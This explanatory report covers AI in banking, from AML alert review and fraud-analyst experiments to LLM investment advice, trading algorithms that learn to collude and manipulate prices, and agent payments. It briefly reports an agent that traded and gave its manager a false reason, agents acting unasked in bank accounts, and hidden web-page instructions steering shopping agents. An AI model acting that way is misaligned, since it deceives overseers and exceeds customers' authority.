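Money-laundering alerts require more research. According to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026), analysts gather identity records, account history, login data, earlier alerts and details of the people the customer pays. They then close the alert, escalate it or file a suspicious activity report with the authorities, and record their reasons. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) cites an estimate that analysts spend 40% to 60% of their investigation time gathering data.

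The analyst's decision often becomes a label for training the next model. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) describes a bank that screens new business customers with a model and uses the cases its staff review to improve the screening.

In card fraud, a chargeback can later show that an analyst was wrong to approve a payment, but money laundering has no equivalent. If an analyst closes an alert about a real launderer, the bank may label the customer as honest, and the next model will learn to give similar customers lower scores. That model will then predict analysts' decisions more than crime. A bank should therefore store the source of each label, so that developers can treat a confirmed fraud differently from an analyst's opinion.

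### How many alerts a team can review

The number of analysts a bank needs is

analysts = alerts per day × minutes per alert ÷ working minutes per analyst

Suppose a bank's models produce 1,000 money-laundering alerts a day and each analyst has six hours a day to review them. An executive at Flagright, which sells software for this work, says in PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock* that an alert takes five minutes on average. At that rate, the bank needs 14 analysts. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, it needs 56.

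Each day, ten analysts who spend five minutes per alert clear 720 alerts, and the backlog grows by 280. To keep up, they would have to cut their average to 3.6 minutes.

Most of this effort goes on false alarms. The FIS article cites an industry estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts are false. If 95% are false, 50 of the 1,000 alerts are real, and an analyst who reads 72 alerts a day sees three or four real ones a day. The table compares a careful analyst with one who closes every alert unread.

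| Out of 1,000 alerts | Careful analyst | Analyst who closes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts caught, out of 50 | 45 | 0 |
| False alarms escalated, out of 950 | 95 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 900 (90%) | 950 (95%) |

The second analyst is useless despite being faster and more often correct, so a manager who judged staff by speed and accuracy would reward the wrong person. Even conscientious analysts may drift towards closing alerts out of habit, because they close hundreds and almost never find out that they missed something.

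A better model raises fewer false alerts. One global bank in the HKMA report says AI cut its false positives by 60%. In the example above, the same cut would leave 430 alerts, which six analysts could review at five minutes per alert, but nearly nine in ten would still be false.

### Experiments with fraud analysts

Two studies tested whether a model's score, and an explanation of it, helped analysts at the online retailer. Both involved researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and the same three professional analysts. The model was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, so the results may not carry over to neural networks. Each explanation listed the six inputs that most affected the score, according to SHAP, LIME or a similar tool called TreeInterpreter.

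The first study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), used 1,300 past payments, half of them fraudulent. In the second, Amarasinghe and colleagues set the share of fraudulent payments at 15%, the actual rate among reviewed payments. They also let analysts escalate cases and showed 500 payments under each condition.

| What analysts saw | First study: accuracy | First study: seconds per case | Second study: accuracy | Second study: seconds per case | Second study: revenue lost |
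|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 | 9.7–11.6% |
| Data, score and random inputs | Not tested | Not tested | 83% | 56 | 9.0% |

In the first study, analysts who saw the model's score worked faster, but their accuracy fell to no better than chance. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. Half the payments were fraudulent, an artificial rate that probably distorted the results. The study's error rates imply that analysts with no explanations approved about three-quarters of the payments, perhaps because they were judging by the fraud rate they were used to at work.

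The second study's main measure was lost revenue, which counts the cost of each kind of mistake. With the values Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, it is

loss = (0.8 × honest payments refused + 3 × frauds approved) ÷ (4 × all honest payments)

where each term is a sum of money. The 4 includes the customer's expected future purchases. If fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value, approving everything would lose 13.2% of revenue. It would also be 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts managed under any condition.

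The score made no significant difference to lost revenue, but it saved 28 seconds per case. Escalations fell from 5.9% of cases to 2.2%, and the researchers counted each one as ten minutes of extra work, so this drop apparently accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. The analysts' own reviews got only slightly faster.

Explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and lists of random inputs did about as well as real explanations. But the real explanations made analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions when they used LIME, an explanation tool, compared with 24% when they saw only the model's score. A bank therefore shouldn't choose an explanation tool by asking analysts whether they find it useful.

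The study had three analysts and about 75 frauds per condition, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. Still, a vendor who claims that explanations improve fraud review should have to show it in a test like this one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The drop in accuracy in the first Feedzai study could be an example, but accuracy rose in the second.

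The largest experiment involving bank staff also had mixed results. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. Some got no AI advice, some got advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a model that used both.

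Participants followed the two models equally often, but neither closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The second model still shifted participants' choices against women and Italians.

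Automation bias also seems to depend on who does the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported it and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other studies used online workers who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when this took extra work. In many alert systems, a reviewer might close an alert with one click but have to write a page of reasons to escalate it. A bank could reduce this imbalance by asking for a short reason in both cases.

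*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. It found no increase under time pressure, though the resulting errors seemed more severe. The study had few such errors to compare, and reading tissue samples is not much like reviewing bank alerts.

The EU's AI Act names automation bias in its rules on human oversight, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out. Those rules will cover consumer credit scoring but not fraud detection.

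### Dividing cases between the model and its reviewers

The retailer sends analysts the payments with middling scores, on the assumption that people are most useful where the model is least certain. But the value of a review is

value = expected loss if the model decides − expected loss if the analyst decides

Suppose a mistake costs the full amount of the payment. On a £2,000 transfer, the model has a 10% chance of being wrong and the analyst 5%, so a review saves £100 on average. On a £40 payment, the model has a 50% chance of being wrong and the analyst 20%, so a review saves £12 on average. The analyst should review the transfer first, even though the model is more certain about it. If the analyst is no better than the model on some type of case, reviewing those cases saves nothing.

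Methods known as "learning to defer" estimate these differences from past cases and assign each new case to the model or to a particular analyst. They need data on how often each analyst misses fraud or stops honest customers, preferably for each type of case. They must also account for how many cases each analyst can handle, or they might send everything to the best one. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) proposes a way to do this for fraud with limited training data. It reports tests on simulated analysts, so we don't know how well the method would work with real ones.

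Measuring an analyst's error rates is hard. To estimate within ten percentage points what share of real alerts an analyst catches, a bank needs about 96 real alerts with known outcomes. An analyst who sees 3.6 real alerts a day would take 27 working days to review that many. Separate estimates for five types of case would take more than six months, if the types were equally common. The bank would also have to find out which of the alerts the analyst closed were real.

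*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) explores an approach that doesn't require error rates for each analyst. A language-model agent investigates difficult cases, and the bank sends a case to a person if the agent disagrees with the fraud model. However, the agent reads explanations of the fraud model's score, so it may repeat the model's mistakes. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigators.

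### Language models that investigate alerts

Several firms now sell or use language-model agents that investigate alerts. They differ most in what a person still has to approve.

| System | What it does | What a person decides | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling Bank's agent | Investigates, writes the record and decides | Not public | 17 seconds per alert |
| FIS's agent, built on Anthropic's Claude | Gathers evidence and recommends a decision | Whether to close each case | Over 90% less for first reviews and about 98% less for deeper ones (projected) |
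| Genpact's agents | Complete the first investigation and recommend a next step | Whether to take regulated action | Up to 80% less (projected) |
| Flagright's agents | Gather evidence and, if the firm allows it, close low-risk alerts | Depends on the firm | One minute instead of five |

The information on Genpact comes from The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews*. None of these reports gives the most important figure, the share of real laundering cases that the system wrongly closes or recommends closing. The Paypers notes that Starling hasn't published its alert volumes or false-positive rates either. In 2024, the FCA fined Starling about €34 million for failings in its financial crime controls, including the lack of a formal method for testing its sanctions screening. Outsiders can't tell whether Starling has tested its new agent thoroughly.

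If analysts spend 40% to 60% of their time assembling data, an agent that did all of that work would cut a ten-hour investigation to between four and six hours. The 98% reduction in FIS's projection, which comes from Amalgamated Bank, would cut it to 12 minutes. For that, the agent would have to do most of the analysis as well, although the bank still holds its investigators accountable for the outcome.

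A few claims are based on actual use. The consultancy McKinsey says it has seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. McKinsey also found that AI agents' reports covered more items on a checklist than analysts' reports did, though a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion.

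Independent experiments are scarce. *AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025), a master's thesis, compared work with and without a language model among 52 anti-money-laundering staff at a Georgian bank. The tasks included checking companies and reading contracts, but not clearing alerts. The abstract describes two randomly assigned groups, but the analysis uses tests meant for comparing the same people under both conditions, so the results aren't a sound basis for a bank's decision to buy such a tool.

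#### Reviewing a summary from a second opaque system

When a language model summarises an alert, the analyst depends on two opaque systems, one that raised the alert and one that describes it. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) shows why banks want such summaries. Analysts looking for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money, found SHAP charts slow to read. They reported forming a first hypothesis faster with a summary in plain English. The paper doesn't show that their hypotheses were more often right. It cites a study in which over 90% of non-experts found similar summaries convincing, which is a little worrying if some are wrong.

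Suppose a customer receives £9,000 from someone who has never paid her before. The summary describes a sudden rise in deposits but leaves out a note on her file saying she was selling her car. Every sentence in the summary is true, but an analyst who reads nothing else will probably escalate the case.

*SCAFDS* (2026) proposes that every claim in a draft suspicious activity report must correspond to a large enough SHAP value. This rule would catch some invented claims, but not the missing note. A SHAP value shows only that an input affected the score, not that the customer's behaviour was suspicious.

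Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, propose a design that deals with omissions more directly. Their language model has to cite its evidence and list separately what supports suspicion, what contradicts it and what is missing. The note about the car should appear as contradicting evidence if the system retrieves it. The system also changes small details of a case to check that the recommendation and the reasons change sensibly.

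In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), a second language model reviews the first one's draft report for coherence and compliance before an investigator revises it. But if both models work from the same incomplete file, the second can't detect what is missing.

### What real review requires

Reviewers need the authority to overrule the system. A bank can unintentionally undermine that authority, for example by setting a target for how often analysts agree with the model. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether decisions turned out to be right. The researchers also recommend checking overrides for bias, since some participants used them to favour applicants like themselves.

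Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that police-style analysts, who look for crimes by the same offender, often checked the AI's suggestions with their usual non-AI method. A bank analyst could similarly open the account history and make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. This takes time. If the bank gives each analyst 360 alerts a day, at one minute each, they can do little more than read the summaries.

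To find out whether the review works, a bank can mix old cases with known outcomes into the ordinary queue. An analyst who reviewed two a day, at about five minutes each, would complete 100 in 50 working days. The bank should disguise the customers' identities and make sure nobody files a report or freezes an account because of a test. Analysts should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones.

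The test is most useful if the AI's advice is wrong in some of the cases. Suppose all 100 cases involve real laundering, and the AI correctly recommends escalating 50 and wrongly recommends closing the other 50. An analyst escalates 45 of the first group and 25 of the second. She catches 70% overall but only half of the cases the AI gets wrong, and catching those is the main reason for having her there. With only 50 such cases, her true rate on them could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%, so the bank should pool results across the team before drawing conclusions about one person.

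Counting how often analysts overrule the AI can't replace this test. If they overrule it in 1% of cases, the AI may be excellent or the analysts may not be checking.

Old cases are also limited because they include only laundering that somebody detected. A bank can partly make up for this by having a second analyst investigate a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first decision or the AI's summary.

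## Language models that recommend trades and make payments

A fraud model only produces a score, but a language model can suggest a portfolio, fill in an order or pay for a purchase. The harm it can do depends largely on what it is allowed to do without human approval. This also affects its rating under the OCC's framework.

With the least delegation, the system gives advice and a person makes the trade or payment. With more, the system prepares the trade or payment, but a person must approve it. With the most, the system acts alone within preset limits.

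| | Investment advice | Trading | Shopping and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Chatbots that suggest a portfolio (live) | Models that rate a share for a trader (studied in research, use by firms unconfirmed) | Google's read-only tool for tracking spending (live) |
| Prepares an action for approval | A draft portfolio change for the client to accept (unconfirmed) | A draft order for a trader to release (unconfirmed) | Microsoft's Copilot Checkout, if the shopper confirms each order (launched January 2026) |
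| Acts alone within limits | Robo-advisers that rebalance portfolios (live, but traditionally without a language model) | A Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, not a language model (has SEC approval) | Agents that pay through Visa's or Mastercard's schemes (announced 2025, scale unknown) |

A limit works only if the agent can't change or ignore it. An agent can ignore an instruction not to spend more than £100, but it can't move money through a bank connection that has no function for doing so. The US broker Charles Schwab is developing connections that would let outside AI tools read balances but not start transactions. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that this restriction would come from the permissions Schwab sets, not from the technical standard behind the connection.

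### How good the investment advice is

Two clients might both describe themselves as aggressive investors. One is 30, has a steady income and won't need the money for decades. The other is 70, has debts and needs the money in two years. A good adviser would give them very different portfolios.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether language models do this. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts and other details varied almost independently of one another. Four OpenAI models built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products. To find out which details mattered, the researchers fitted simpler models that predicted the recommended percentages from the clients' details.

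The table shows how much of the predictive weight for shares came from the client's stated risk tolerance. It also shows how similar clients' portfolios were to each other, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

| Model | Weight on risk tolerance | The same, with web search | Similarity | The same, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
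| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Relying on one detail can be reasonable. For GPT-4o, 84% of the weight for tax-advantaged accounts came from whether the client was saving for education, which is sensible because one of those products was a college savings plan. Ross and Lo had no human advisers for comparison, and they cite an earlier study of 32 models that judged the reliance on risk tolerance broadly appropriate.

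Their main criticism still seems right. Risk tolerance is a client's willingness to take risks, but an adviser must also consider whether the client can afford to lose the money. People also tend to overstate their tolerance when markets are rising. A model that mostly repeats the client's own answer about risk therefore adds little protection.

Web search was only a partial remedy. It made portfolios more diversified but, for the three newer models, also more alike. When search was merely available, the model didn't use it for any client, and when the instructions encouraged searching, the model used it for 0.7% of clients. A firm that advertises an adviser with "access to live market data" should therefore check how often the adviser uses that access.

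Other language models acting as judges generally preferred the rationales GPT-5.4 wrote after a search, even though its portfolios had become less personal. A firm that checked only the quality of the explanations would have concluded that the advice had improved.

Other studies have found biases that a client would struggle to notice. In *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025), Lee, Lee and colleagues gave models balanced arguments about investments and found that most preferred large companies and contrarian strategies, which bet against recent price moves. The models often kept their first judgement when the researchers added evidence against it. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models tended to copy an analyst's rating in the report they were reading, even when the rating was fake.

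The order in which a firm lists the options can also affect the choice, according to research reviewed in *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026). The paper investigates whether developers can strengthen or weaken an investment preference by adjusting a single neuron. Such an adjustment might help a firm remove a bias, but a dishonest firm could use it to favour its own funds, and clients would see no sign of it in the advice.

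A firm can look for these problems by reversing the order of the products, deleting the analyst's rating, or changing the client's time horizon from 30 years to two, and running each version many times. The first two changes shouldn't affect the portfolio much, but the third should.

#### Suitability and records

Firms that give personal investment advice generally have to learn about the client's goals, finances and experience, and recommend something that suits them. In the EU, firms must also give retail clients a written report explaining why the recommendation is suitable. US brokers need a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in a retail customer's best interest. They must keep the information they collected from the customer, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has largely let them decide which recommendations need a written reason.

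A useful record of a language model's advice would include the client's details as the model received them, the list of products in its original order, the instructions, any documents the model retrieved, the model version, the output and any changes a person made. Someone could then run the case again. The record would show what the model recommended and what information it had, but not which information determined the answer.

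The model's own rationale can't fill this gap, because it may leave out what drove the recommendation. In at least one safety test, a language-model agent made a trade and then gave its manager a false reason for it.

A firm is safer basing the suitability report on rules outside the model. For example, it could cap shares at 20% of the portfolio for anyone who needs the money within three years, and have software reject the model's proposal if it chooses 70%. If the model chooses 15% for another client, the firm can explain why that was acceptable even though it can't explain exactly why the model chose it.

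### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

A firm can test its own adviser, but trading algorithms also respond to one another. Suppose two traders both know an asset is worth £12 more than its current price, and each unit either of them buys raises the price by £1. They buy at the same time and pay the same final price.

| | Units bought | Price rise | Profit per unit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
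| Both compete | 4 each | £8 | £4 | £16 each |
| Both hold back | 3 each | £6 | £6 | £18 each |
| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | £7.50 | £4.50 | £20.25 and £13.50 |

Both traders earn more if they both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. Human traders would normally need an agreement to resist this temptation. Such an agreement hurts other investors because the price then reflects less of what the traders know.

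Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a more realistic version of this market, with random orders from other investors and a market maker who sets the price. Their traders were two copies of a simple learning algorithm called Q-learning, which is neither a language model nor a neural network. Each copy keeps a table of estimates, one for every order size in every situation it can recognise. After each trade, it updates one entry:

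new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

Each algorithm usually picks the order size with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often over time. The two algorithms can't exchange messages. The only market data each one has are the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value.

In markets with little random trading, the algorithms ended up earning about 10% more than competing traders would. Even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more in the example above. By the researchers' measure, the algorithms captured about three-quarters of the possible gain.

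#### Two ways to the same profits

When random trading is low, an unusual price is a sign that somebody has traded too much. When Dou and colleagues forced the price away from its normal level, both algorithms traded aggressively for about two periods before holding back again. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. The fear of such a price war is supposed to stop either trader from trading too much.

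When random trading is high, prices carry too little information for this to work, but the algorithms still trade cautiously because of a flaw in how they learn, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose an algorithm places a large order just as other investors happen to push the price against it. It loses a lot, lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. After a lucky gain, it keeps placing large orders until the estimate becomes accurate, so only the bad luck has a lasting effect.

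The algorithm's table has only about 46,500 entries, few enough to print in full. The researchers still had to disturb the market and watch the response to find out what the algorithms had learned. Someone who can read one trader's model may not be able to predict how two of them will behave together.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a follow-up in which more advanced algorithms that can plan ahead learned to manipulate prices. Again without communicating, the algorithms pushed a rising price above the asset's value and then sold to investors who were following the trend.

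#### Would this happen in a real market?

The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle. At one trade per second during normal US market hours, that is more than three years for the shortest run and more than 8,000 for the longest. At one trade per millisecond, the range is less than a day to more than eight years. In discussion slides that share the paper's title, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang (2025) asks whether firms would train for that long, and whether market conditions would stay the same while they did.

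A firm could train its algorithm in a simulator first, but the real market may differ from the simulated one. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of research on goods markets, cites work in which collusion broke down when trained algorithms moved to a different market. Goldstein argues that the usual worry about whether laboratory results carry over hardly applies to algorithms, because they have no awareness of being in a laboratory. That argument doesn't address differences between the markets themselves.

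Faster learning would weaken the objection about time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that newer algorithms learned to collude much faster than Q-learning, though only in some runs. Language models may be quicker still. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model sellers reached stable high prices after an average of 195 rounds, but a language model paired with a Q-learning seller never did so in 20 runs of 1,000 rounds each. Dou and colleagues also gave their traders identical algorithms in the main experiments, so a market with varied algorithms may be less prone to collusion. But they warn that trading firms often build on similar models.

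Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) make the most detailed challenge to the claim that the sellers punish price cuts. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, they trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers and then stopped them from learning. When one seller cut its price, the other cut its own, and both later returned to high prices, as earlier research had found. But the same thing happened when one seller raised its price, which punishment for price cuts wouldn't explain. The sellers kept prices high because they had never discovered the best way to undercut their partners, which would have earned them 17.5% more on average.

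The study covers sellers of goods, so it doesn't refute the result for securities. Dou and colleagues checked that small changes in strategy wouldn't raise a trader's profits, but a larger change might, so somebody should run the study's tests on their traders. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each seller with an unfamiliar one, the extra margin from collusion fell by 80%. This suggests that regulators could disrupt collusion by changing who trades with whom, at least until the algorithms learn again.

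#### Why laws based on intent fit badly

US price-fixing law requires an agreement, and securities fraud generally requires intent or recklessness. In these simulations, the firms make no agreement. Each firm sets its algorithm to maximise profit, which is legal, and the algorithm learns from its own gains and losses. An investigator would find no plan to collude in the firms' emails or code.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that "collusion" is the wrong word if there is no agreement or intent. His objection to the word is reasonable, but other investors get the same bad prices whatever the behavior is called. Goldstein argues that regulators may need a different approach for algorithms.

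EU law defines market manipulation partly by its effects on prices, so it might cover the follow-up experiment, in which algorithms inflated a price. The definition fits the main experiment less well, because a trader who buys three units instead of four isn't misleading anyone and has no duty to buy more. To enforce a law against excessive profits, a regulator would need to know how much competing traders would have earned. Dou and colleagues can calculate this because they built the market, but a regulator can't do so with any confidence for a real one. It may be more practical to require firms to test a new algorithm against copies of itself and against other algorithms before using it.

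### How agent payment schemes work

Shopping agents raise the simpler question of whether the customer allowed them to spend the money. According to TechInformed, Visa announced Intelligent Commerce in April 2025 and added the Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare, that October. Mastercard introduced Agent Pay in April 2025, and PayPal launched services for agents in October.

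These schemes try to establish who the agent is, what the customer asked for and how much the agent may spend. Visa's protocol identifies the agent by a digital signature, which the agent makes with a secret key and the shop checks with a matching public key. Mastercard issues a token, a substitute for the card number that is tied to a particular agent, so a thief can't simply use it elsewhere.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which several payment companies support, has the customer digitally sign her instructions, which are called a mandate. She can approve an exact basket or, if she won't be there when the agent buys, set conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. If anyone later changes "£120" to "£220" in the mandate, the signature no longer matches.

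A complete record of this kind is strong evidence that the customer gave the agent authority to make a purchase, but it does not show why the agent chose one product over another. The signatures would be equally valid whether the agent found the best offer, picked the first shop in the list, or followed a hidden instruction on a shop's web page.

### Agents that banks didn't approve

Many agents don't use these schemes. On 22 October 2026, the news site Axios reported that large US banks had found outside AI agents working in customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* explains that customers had often given the agents their passwords, which breaks the banks' terms. Some agents also seemed to act without being asked. One phoned a bank to complain without consulting the account holder.

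Customers can also connect an agent through a data-sharing company. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) describes how Meta's agent, Muse, uses services such as Plaid to analyse a person's spending. The password is correct whether an agent is following a customer's wishes or has gone beyond them, and a senior bank official told Axios that banks have trouble telling the difference.

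Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed case of a customer losing money through the reported activity. Morgan Stanley had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and Schwab's chief executive said the company blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week.

Several banks now block outside agents but let approved services read account data. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, also suggested read-only access as an option for cautious banks. Besides safety, the banks may have a financial motive. Realtid's *Bankerna* notes that agents that move money to whichever account pays the most interest could make deposits more expensive for banks.

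#### Who bears the loss

Some banks' contracts make customers liable for what their AI agents do. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even if the agent exceeds its authority. Realtid reports that the customer must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof and show it to the bank on request. The customer remains liable until the bank hears about the withdrawal. JPMorgan Chase and Citi also hold customers liable for losses from outside agents, and Citi's terms apply even if someone hacks the agent. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi's customers take on no extra liability when they use the bank's own AI tools.

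These terms don't necessarily decide who pays, because they can't automatically override federal consumer protection law (Black Enterprise, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, 2026). For electronic transfers from a bank account, US law generally requires the bank to prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment. This seems to conflict with a contract that makes the customer prove she withdrew permission. But the law also treats a payment as authorised if the customer gave someone else the means to make it and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. The wording assumes that a person made the payment, so courts may have to decide how it applies to software.

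Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that only American Express protects cardholders against an AI agent's mistakes. The article relies mainly on the head of a company that sells identity checks, so customers may want to confirm this with their card issuer. Shops have been changing their terms, and Target now treats an agent's purchases as authorised by the customer.

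### One purchase from mandate to dispute

Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy waterproof walking boots in size 6, for no more than £120 including delivery, by Friday. The agent buys a pair for £118. A well-designed scheme would keep the following records.

| Record | Content | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Her instructions and digital signature, Monday 10:02 | What she asked for |
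| Limits | One purchase, up to £120, expires Friday | How much she allowed the agent to spend |
| Agent's identity | A signature that matches the agent's registered key | Which agent placed the order |
| Basket | One pair of "water-resistant" boots, size 6, £118 | What the shop offered |
| Payment log | Payment approved, Monday 10:06 | That the payment was within the limits |

If the agent tried to buy a second pair of boots, the payment network could decline the payment automatically, because the mandate allows only one purchase. It is harder for the network to check whether the boots are waterproof, because it mostly receives the shop's name, an amount and a token.

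The boots leak, and the customer asks her card issuer for a refund. She can't easily claim that she never authorised the agent, because she signed the mandate. She can't claim that the shop misdescribed the boots either, since it only called them water-resistant. Her best argument is that she authorised waterproof boots and the agent bought water-resistant ones. The mandate and the basket together support this, but the issuer may still tell her to return the boots to the shop or complain to the company that runs the agent.

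Suppose the boots are waterproof, but she later finds the same pair for £85 at another shop. The agent stayed within its limits, so the payment records don't help her. If the company saved the agent's search results, they might show that the cheaper offer was among them. To find out why the agent didn't choose that offer, the company could repeat the search 100 times and list the cheaper shop first in half of them. If the agent nearly always picks whichever shop comes first, the order of the results probably determined its choice. The company can run this test only if it has kept the web pages and the version of the model that the agent used on Monday.

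## Monitoring a model in use and stopping it

A model can pass every test before launch and still fail a year later, because customers, fraudsters and the bank's own data feeds keep changing. The people who run it have to notice the failure early and be able to stop the model even if they don't yet know the cause.

### What to watch

The table lists checks for a model that scores card payments. Models for credit and for detecting money laundering need similar checks, though their outcomes take longer to become known.

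| | Every day | Every month | After each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Blank fields, impossible values, late feeds | The mix of countries, shops and devices | Whether old and new versions receive the same data |
| Scores | The share of payments in each score band | The stability index, by market and customer group | How many payments cross the threshold |
| Decisions | Refusals, by number and value | Refusals by customer group | Which payments the two versions treat differently |
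| Confirmed outcomes | New fraud reports, by date of payment | Recall, precision and calibration for older payments | Losses on each version's share of payments |
| Complaints | Jumps in calls about refused payments | Causes, and how often the customer was right | Complaints per 1,000 refusals |
| Reviewers' overrides | Jumps in overrides, and the backlog | Results on test cases | Overrides where the versions disagree |

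Recent payments look safer than they are because customers haven't reported all the fraud yet. A bank can correct for this by comparing payments of the same age. If customers reported 655 of February's payments as fraud within 30 days of making them, and 900 of March's, the fraud getting past the model has probably risen by about 37%, provided the number of payments and the speed of reporting stayed the same.

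### How drift happens

Drift is a change in the data, or in what the data predict, after a model has been trained. When a bank starts serving customers in Spain, more of its model's inputs are Spanish payments. When thieves switch from buying phones to buying groceries, the inputs may change little, but a grocery payment is now more likely to be fraudulent than it was in the training data.

Thieves often cause this second kind of change on purpose. Someone with 500 stolen cards can try payments of £200, £100 and £60 until one gets through, then use the other cards to spend the same amount at the same type of shop. The bank refuses fewer payments and its scores look normal, while its losses rise.

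The model's own decisions also cause drift, because the fraud it blocks is missing from later training data, as happened at Stripe. The next version may learn that a once-risky shop is safe, and thieves can return there. An honest customer whose card the bank keeps refusing may also switch to another, leaving a thin payment history that can look riskier.

### Why outcomes arrive too late

Suppose a gang finds a method that the model misses and steals £20,000 a day, or £600,000 over 30 days. At Ant, customers reported about two-thirds of known fraud within 30 days. If the bank's customers reported fraud as quickly, with reports of each day's thefts arriving evenly over the next 30 days, the bank would have heard about only £200,000 of the losses by day 30.

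Solozobov calls the wait for outcomes the "blind period". Banks also need time to check and approve a repaired model, and he estimates the two delays together can last six months or more.

Some monitoring software fills the gap by estimating performance from the model's own scores. If the model is calibrated, 1,000 payments with an average score of 0.06 should include about 60 frauds. But if thieves change their methods and the true number rises to 120 while the average score stays the same, the estimate is still 60. Solozobov warns that such estimates tend to be too optimistic when the bank most needs an accurate one.

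Monitoring the inputs may also fail to show that a model's performance has dropped. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health application whose precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that ran without outcome data gave a reliable warning. The monitors tested 22 inputs at every step, so they occasionally raised alarms by chance before anything had changed.

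Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), who work at American Express, propose a detector of this type in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. They report that it finds more real changes than earlier methods when computing power is limited. But if the inputs look the same as before, the scores will too, and no analysis of either can show that their meaning has changed.

A bank can find out sooner whether some payments were fraudulent by asking customers. Each day, it could message 1,000 randomly chosen people whose payments scored just below the threshold and ask whether they made the payment. If 3% of such payments are normally fraudulent, it would expect about 30 frauds a day, and a jump to 60 would be obvious within a day or two. This check would still miss fraud that gets very low scores.

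### The population stability index

Banks often summarise changes in scores with the population stability index:

index = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

The sum covers all the score bands. For each band, e is the expected share of payments, usually taken from the test data, and a is the actual share. Here is an example with three bands.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
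| Low risk | 90% | 85% | −0.05 × ln(0.85 ÷ 0.90) = 0.0029 |
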